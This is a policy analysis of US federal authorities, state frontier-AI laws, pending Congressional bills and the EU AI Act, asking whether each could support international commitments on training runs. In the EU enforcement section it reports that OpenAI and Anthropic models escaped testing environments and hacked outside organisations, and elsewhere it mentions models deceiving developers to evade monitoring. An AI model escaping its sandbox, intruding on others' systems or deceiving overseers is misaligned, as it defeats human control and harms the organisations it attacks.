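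Lawyers have been more doubtful about existing legal authority. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no agency has the authority to restrict frontier models, rather than particular uses such as medical devices, and that Congress would have to act. A 2024 legal memo, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, reaches a slightly more hopeful conclusion, that existing powers might achieve some of the goals of a tracking and licensing system, but that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

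The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, comes closest to providing the necessary powers. The Biden administration used the information-gathering power in its Title VII to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). That power also lets the government inspect records and premises when it needs to do so to administer the act. A president could probably use it again to learn about large training runs, although critics said Biden had stretched the law.

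To stop a training run, the president would have to rely on Title I, which includes a power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory the president could use it to allocate chips away from training. But the government has barely used this power since the Korean War, and Rozenshtein points out that courts are sceptical when agencies claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. The president must also make formal findings, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* accepts that advanced chips, but not model weights, might qualify as scarce. Even for chips, the findings would be hard to justify, because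 a president who halted a run for safety reasons wouldn't be trying to obtain chips for defence.

The penalties for disobeying a Title I order are also uneven. Executives would take the possible prison term of up to a year seriously, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

The DPA is also temporary. Its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them only to September 2026. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the act again. The stopgap that President Trump signed on 2 September funds the government only until 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the DPA may soon need another extension. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it for five years but limit Title I to declared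 emergencies and disasters. A president who based a ten-year agreement on the DPA would depend on Congress to keep renewing it in a usable form.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit because it targets dealings with foreign persons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests using it to scrutinise foreign customers who rent American computing power. The Act offers little help against an American company training a model on its own chips, and Lawfare dismissed it as a basis for requiring developers to submit models for vetting.

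Export controls have had the most dramatic effect so far. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export control bureau later told Congress the order had needed no review by other agencies.

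The order's legality is uncertain. Someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or source code, so the company may not have "exported" anything, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A lawsuit filed that month makes the same argument. Even if the order was lawful, it controlled only who could use finished models. A developer that lost its foreign staff and customers could still have started a larger training run without telling anyone.

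The government also gets results by asking. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. An agreement would be hard to build on this kind of pressure. The administration hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, so China couldn't tell what American companies have to do, and the next president could drop the framework without a vote.

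Government contracts can also impose conditions, but companies can refuse them. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic resisted, and the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered a government-wide ban. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond what the statute allows. A contract clause requiring notice and evaluation would likewise bind only developers that wanted government business enough to accept it.

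Existing law mostly hinders the sharing of evidence. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains. A Chinese inspector might therefore need an export licence to examine an American developer's weights. The Commerce Department could grant one, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authorisation. A new statute could provide that authorisation and set its limits.

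A president could probably collect notices of large training runs under existing law, and might be able to halt one until a court ruled on the order. That could be enough for a short emergency pause of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes. For the notice-and-evaluation commitment, the United States would also need legislation that puts a standing duty on every developer to undergo testing, sets adequate penalties and permits the results to be shared. Without that legislation, the agreement would be as exposed to a court challenge as Obama's Paris target was. But Congress could pass it between signature and ratification, as Britain's Parliament did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

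### Commitments that need less law

| Commitment | Whose behaviour it governs | New regulatory law needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | The armed forces | None |
| Incident hotline | Government officials | None to open it, but a reporting duty to make it reliable |
| Shared evaluations | Developers whose models are tested | None if voluntary, but powers over access and disclosure if compulsory |
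| Notice and evaluation above a compute threshold | All frontier developers | All five powers |

A ban on AI control of nuclear launch needs the least domestic law because, like the ban on biological weapons, it mainly restricts the government. Under the 1961 arms control statute, a binding ban might still need a vote of approval in the Senate or Congress, but it would not need a law that regulates companies. Verification would be harder because, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes, states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities.

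Two governments can also open a hotline without a statute, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel. The channel's usefulness depends on what officials know. If a developer conceals that a model has escaped its controls, American officials won't be able to report the escape. A federal requirement that developers report incidents would help, though some state laws already require reports.

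Governments could begin sharing evaluations without any new law. They could agree on test questions and methods, and exchange results with developers' consent. But a company with an alarming model has the most reason to refuse testing, and compelling it would require a statute. Secure hardware might make consent easier to get. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would run only code both sides had approved, which would let a foreign government test a model without seeing its weights. They doubt, however, that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. In the meantime, the two governments could run voluntary tests on less sensitive models, which would give Congress a working procedure to examine before deciding whether to make it compulsory.

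## Do US state laws and federal bills give Washington a basis for a commitment?

Most of the powers an AI commitment would need have to come from legislation, and so far the states have passed more of it than Congress. By August 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on frontier AI safety, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). If Washington could base a commitment to China on those laws, it wouldn't have to wait for Congress.

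### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
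|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
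| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on these risks, and an anonymous channel inside large developers | No special protection |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a framework must also cover things such as independent assessments, protection for unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents.

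SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The act doesn't name any, so this duty is weak now. But if the United States and China agreed on a way to test models and a standards body published it, covered companies would have to address it in their frameworks without any new law.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. New York has had nothing to enforce yet.

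### How far these laws would carry a commitment

Take the sample promise that no company will start a training run above 10^26 FLOP without notice and an agreed evaluation. The state laws use the same threshold, so they cover roughly the right models. They give officials much less than the promise needs:

- **Knowing about training runs.** Neither act requires notice before a run starts. California mostly learns about a model when the developer publishes a report at release, although large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
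- **Inspecting.** Officials read what developers send them and have no right under either act to enter a data centre. Legislators considered compulsory outside audits for both bills and then dropped them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts in its comparison of state and foreign rules. Illinois does require such audits.
- **Stopping a run.** Neither state can do this. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature had voted to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the amendments took that out.
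- **Punishing breaches.** If a company has a 20% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine deters it only from violations worth less than $200,000.
- **Sharing evidence.** California can pass incident reports to the federal government. It has no procedure for giving them to a foreign one.

SB 53 might be more useful than it looks, because it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once a company includes it in its framework. If the leading developers committed in their frameworks to give notice of large training runs, California could fine one that failed to do so. But a company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so China would be relying on a promise that an American company could change.

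### Why a state can't make the promise itself

The Constitution bars states outright from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires them to get Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts have read the clause narrowly, so states make many minor arrangements with foreign governments without asking Congress.

One of the more ambitious state agreements is California's with Quebec, which links their carbon permit markets. The first Trump administration sued to end it in 2019. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020, finding that the deal was neither a treaty nor the kind of compact that needs Congress's consent, partly because California remained free to change its own programme or leave. California could probably agree with a foreign AI institute to compare testing methods on the same basis. But the same freedom to leave would make a state's promise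 on AI of little use to China, which would want assurance that the limits would last.

Two Supreme Court decisions limit what states can do even when they sign no agreement. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion to adjust them, and the state law reduced his bargaining power. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court ruled 5–4 against a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle such claims through a voluntary process. None of the agreements expressly overrode state law, but the majority held that California's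 approach conflicted with the president's.

SB 53 is legally safer than either of those laws because it treats all large developers alike and is about public safety, which states have always regulated. It would be more vulnerable if it singled out Chinese companies, or if the federal government made an agreement that the law obstructed. For example, Washington might promise Beijing to keep the results of joint tests secret while a state ordered companies to publish them. *Garamendi* suggests that the agreement could prevail, although *Medellín* shows that a president can't always make states comply with an international obligation.

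State laws also have a practical limit, because California can fine a company that does business there but can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

### What the states have supplied

The states have given Congress definitions, and one can see this in successive federal drafts. The first serious proposal of 2026, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, departed from the state laws in several places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified three differences:

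- The draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as large.
- It didn't require the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident.
- Its list of serious incidents left out a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

By July all three differences were gone. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which grew out of the draft, has no revenue test in its basic definition of a developer, refers to "a single incident" and includes deception by a model. It also uses the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion. If American negotiators ever have to define a reportable AI incident for a treaty, they will probably start from California's wording.

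Companies have also got used to complying with such rules. CSIS found that every set of rules it compared, including the EU's, requires developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. A developer that already does these things for California would need to do little more to comply with a treaty that required them.

That makes it doubtful that state laws push companies towards a treaty. The bribery law created demand for a convention because American companies lost contracts because of it. The state AI laws cost companies very little, and CSIS observes that the bills that passed were modest and mirrored what industry was already doing. They do create pressure for a single national rule. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation by August, according to ARI. Facing three state laws, with more on the way,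 gives a company a reason to want one federal law, but not a reason to want the same law in China.

### From blocking state laws to a federal floor

For most of 2025, the federal debate was about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Its supporters first tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal rules. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December, which Axios described as a major defeat for the White House. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concludes that preemption without a meaningful federal standard had no political chance of success.

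President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't override state law on its own; only a statute, a treaty or a regulation authorised by Congress can. So the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states, on grounds such as that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) explains. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

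The interstate commerce argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. Experts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the order might discourage some Republican legislators but would leave the states with "a clear lane" while Congress was deadlocked. They were largely right about frontier AI, since Illinois later approved a stricter law than California's.

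In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on a scale that alarmed officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the announcement, most visibly among administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks.

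During this period, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 proposals, the draft would replace those laws with federal duties. An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which had a budget of $15 million. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws.

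Obernolte and Trahan responded on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, by introducing its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. This version would override new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill. That is narrower than a ban on all state AI laws, but it is still broad preemption for frontier AI, because those are the main things that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

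In the Senate, negotiators from both parties worked on a draft that went further. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce a bill within days. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their rival proposal, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards and the preservation of state powers (ARI published the letter). The Senate talks then stalled. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared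 committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Within about a year, Congress went from considering preemption without a federal standard to considering preemption with one. The main proposals of December 2026 include federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

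### The three proposals of December 2026

All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how early the government can step in.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
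| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or public use |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving Washington a basis for the sample commitment. A release licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would come too late, after the training run was over. Evaluators who work inside a company could see a run being prepared. Hashim and colleagues think that CAISI's powers to limit the pace of development and require meaningful human oversight would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A government with those powers would have some means of keeping a promise to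 another country to slow development.

Its sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. When they published an outline in November, Representative Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" and said it would include civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Commerce Secretary's emergency halting power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028. A treaty that relied on them couldn't sensibly take effect much before then, but negotiators could draft it in the meantime.

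The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three with an earlier text that shows in detail how such a regulator might work. Several provisions of the July version would matter to a negotiator:

- The regulator could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The United States would need another act of Congress to join a treaty with a lower one.
- A model would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A treaty partner that bore some of the risk and got few of the benefits might not accept that test.
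- The definition of catastrophic risk left out lawful activity by the federal government. The bill would therefore do nothing for an agreement about military AI.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation *per day*, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). If each day of a 90-day run counted as one violation, the fine would be $90 million. That is far more than California can impose, but it would still not deter a company that expected to gain $1 billion.
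- In an emergency the government could suspend a model's development as well as its release.

These laws and bills give little attention to international cooperation. The July FRONTIER Act required developers to explain how they incorporated "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", much as SB 53 does. That helps keep American practice close to foreign practice, but it doesn't let an official show a Chinese inspector anything. The bill also had a procedure for sending safety reports securely to state attorneys general who asked for them. Congress could write a similar one for foreign verifiers, with tighter limits on what they see. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals mentions such a power.

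The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller bill, has a more direct international motive. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. This tracking would help the government measure the problem, but it would not oblige developers to slow down.

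If Congress wants its AI law to support a treaty, it could add three short provisions to any of these bills. One would authorise the regulator to share specified evidence with a treaty partner. Another would let the regulator raise or lower thresholds to match an agreement, and a third would authorise certain agreements in advance, as the CLOUD Act does. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments took a much looser approach, asking the president to seek international agreements on ozone, but were still useful ten years later.

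### Does a negotiator need a single national rule?

Supporters of preemption can argue that a country with one rule is easier to negotiate with. An American official could tell China exactly what US developers have to do, and no state legislature could change it the following year. One agency would hold all the evidence. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, also points out that the federal government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and the ability to coordinate with international partners. States mostly lack both as well.

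Preemption can also win votes for a stricter federal law. Developers and their allies in Congress want relief from state laws and might accept stricter federal rules in return. Without that trade, the law might not pass, and the negotiator would have no national rule to offer.

The opposing argument is that a weak federal law with broad preemption would leave the United States with less than it has now. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty to publish some documents, developers would no longer face California's whistleblower rules or Illinois's compulsory audits. The July FRONTIER Act also gave developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If a law with that schedule cancelled the state rules on its first day, neither those rules nor the federal publication duty would bind developers during that year.

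A weak law might also last. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft that Anthropic circulated to legislators in October to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft could forestall stronger regulation, and even make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. A weak law that lasted in this way would block a stricter treaty.

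Which argument is better depends on what the treaty promises. Most proposed AI agreements would set minimum standards. If the United States promised that every large training run would go through certain tests, a state that demanded additional tests wouldn't put the country in breach. A federal minimum is enough to keep that kind of promise, and the United States has set such minimums before. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act, which sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections.

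A treaty in which each country agreed to accept the other's safety tests would, by contrast, require federal preemption of state law. If the treaty allowed a model that passed in China to go on sale in the United States, a state that insisted on testing it again would put the United States in breach. Congress could limit preemption to the tests that the treaty covers. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to start with such a treaty, however, because each has little trust in the other's companies.

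So a negotiator needs a strong federal law much more than one that preempts state laws. The best argument for preemption is that it could win votes in Congress for a federal law. The concession needed to win those votes seems to have shrunk since 2025, when supporters of preemption offered no federal standard at all. It could grow again if the president refuses to sign a bill without preemption.

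### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Bills that haven't passed die when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors of these proposals will have to reintroduce them.

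The clearest change is that Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. The bills of 2026 stalled because nobody brought them to one. Democrats will also run the committees that call company executives to testify. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres from January. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, which suggest where its new majority might begin.

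Getting enough votes in the Senate is harder. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, so gaining seven would bring them to 54, six short of the 60 needed to end debate. Leaders could attach an AI law to a spending bill that Congress has to pass, as they did with the 2020 law on HFC refrigerants, but that works only if the president prefers the whole package to a government shutdown.

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 54 Democrats in the Senate, at least 13 Republicans would have to vote to override. So far one House Republican has put her name to the SAFE AI Act.

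But a veto isn't certain. Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects with bipartisan support, and a president who already holds back model releases informally might accept a law that gave him formal authority to do so. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour a lighter law. Such a compromise would probably give the regulator fewer powers over training. The White House has also asked for preemption in every proposal it has made.

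The veto matters less for an international commitment than these numbers suggest, because the president who could veto the law would also have to make the agreement. If Trump wanted a binding deal with China on frontier AI, he would have a reason to sign the law that made it credible, and many Republicans would probably follow him. If he didn't want one, Congress could override his veto but couldn't make him negotiate. In that case, the law would be useful internationally under a later president. A regulator created in 2027 would have about two years of experience by January 2029, when a new president could offer other countries limits that American companies already had to obey.

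## Do the EU's rules for general-purpose models let it bind itself abroad?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. It adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and since August 2026 EU officials have been able to demand information from frontier developers, test their models and fine them. Regulating first also has a more direct legal benefit for the EU than for the United States, because the EU can gain the sole right to make treaties on a subject by legislating on it. If prior regulation makes it easier for any government to bind itself internationally, it should do so for the EU.

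### What developers have to do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out.

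The stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. When the EU adopted the Act, training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and only a handful of companies were doing it, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These developers have to:

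- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it;
- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

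McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyberattacks.

The Act's threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so the Act covers more models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but only to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms become more efficient. A treaty with a lower threshold might not justify a change.

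The Act leaves out most of the detail about how to test a model or reduce a risk. A voluntary Code of Practice fills this in, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and prove in another way that it does.

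### The first months of enforcement

These duties took effect in August 2025, but for a year the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

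The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's first major revision of the Act, came into force six days before those powers began. It delayed a large part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, by 12 to 16 months, but left the frontier rules alone. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. It also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, solely responsible for most products that a company builds on its own model (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026).

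The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then it also had a harder case to deal with, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai).

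Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had not fined either company.

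The Commission may not have the authority to punish either company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text partly supports this view, since the duty to assess risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. A treaty on training runs would also depend on whether the Act applies before a model goes on the market, because the treaty would govern what developers do before they have anything to sell.

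### How a law on lorry drivers created a treaty power

The EU can act only where its member states have given it the power. Its founding treaties gave it wide powers to make internal rules but covered agreements with other countries in much less detail. The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a 1971 case about rest breaks for lorry crews.

In 1962 several European countries signed an agreement on the working hours of crews in international road transport, usually called ERTA, but too few ratified it for it to take effect. Talks on a new version began in 1967. In March 1969 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted its own regulation on drivers' hours. A year later its six member states agreed on a common position and went on negotiating with the other countries themselves. The Commission sued, arguing that the power to negotiate now belonged to the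 Community.

The court agreed that once the Community had adopted common rules, member states could no longer take on obligations to other countries that affected those rules, whether they acted alone or together. If France could promise Switzerland one limit on driving hours and Germany could promise another, the rule would no longer be common. But the Commission still lost the case, because the talks had begun before the regulation existed and the court thought that changing negotiators so late could have put the agreement at risk.

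The ERTA principle is now part of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 216 lists when the EU may make an international agreement, and Article 3(2) lists when only the EU may do so, including when an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

Where the EU has sole power, the Council of the EU (ministers from the member states) approves an international agreement, generally after the European Parliament has consented. Where power is shared, the member states often join alongside the EU, and each has to complete its own ratification procedures, which gives many more people a chance to block the agreement. In 2016, for example, the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

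ERTA comes closer than anything in American law to a legal rule that regulation comes first, because passing the internal law can create the exclusive power to make the treaty. But internal law isn't always required, since Article 216 also allows agreements that are necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives. In 1977 the court accepted that the Community had the power to make an agreement with Switzerland about barges on the Rhine before it had any internal rules on the subject, although it objected to other parts of the agreement. And if the EU has no rules on a subject, its member states can usually make treaties themselves. EU legislation therefore often determines *who* can make a commitment, and it takes that freedom away from national governments.

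### Testing the doctrine on an AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first treaty to which the EU has applied this doctrine on the basis of the AI Act. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, less than three months after adopting the Act. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May.

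The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the convention coincides "to a large extent" with the AI Act and other EU laws, so joining it may affect common rules. The EU therefore has exclusive power to join, and "only the Union should become a party". Under the decision, the EU will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. Unlike the United States with the Basel Convention, the EU didn't have to wait for a separate implementing law.

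The convention and the Act were drafted in parallel, although on those dates domestic regulation clearly came first. The EU authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, when the Act was still a bill, and both texts were finished within weeks of each other in spring 2024. EU case law allows this because the court considers how common rules will foreseeably develop as well as the rules already in force.

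The doctrine has also made it harder for the convention to take effect. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU isn't a member state, and its 27 countries, which are, can't ratify while the EU has exclusive power. So the three must come from the other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, so it was not yet in force.

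The Council has left itself a way around this, though it did so to secure voting rights. It wants the EU to have 27 votes in the body that will run the convention. If other members refuse, the Commission is supposed to propose that EU countries join the convention too.

### How little the convention asks

The convention commits its members to general principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for privacy. They must give people a way to complain when AI affects their human rights, and have measures for assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold, requires no particular test of a frontier model and provides for no inspectors. It goes no further towards limiting dangerous AI than requiring governments to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses.

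The convention also excludes national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Council's decision tells the Commission not to discuss national security at meetings of the convention's members.

Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared that it would apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so European companies should notice little change.

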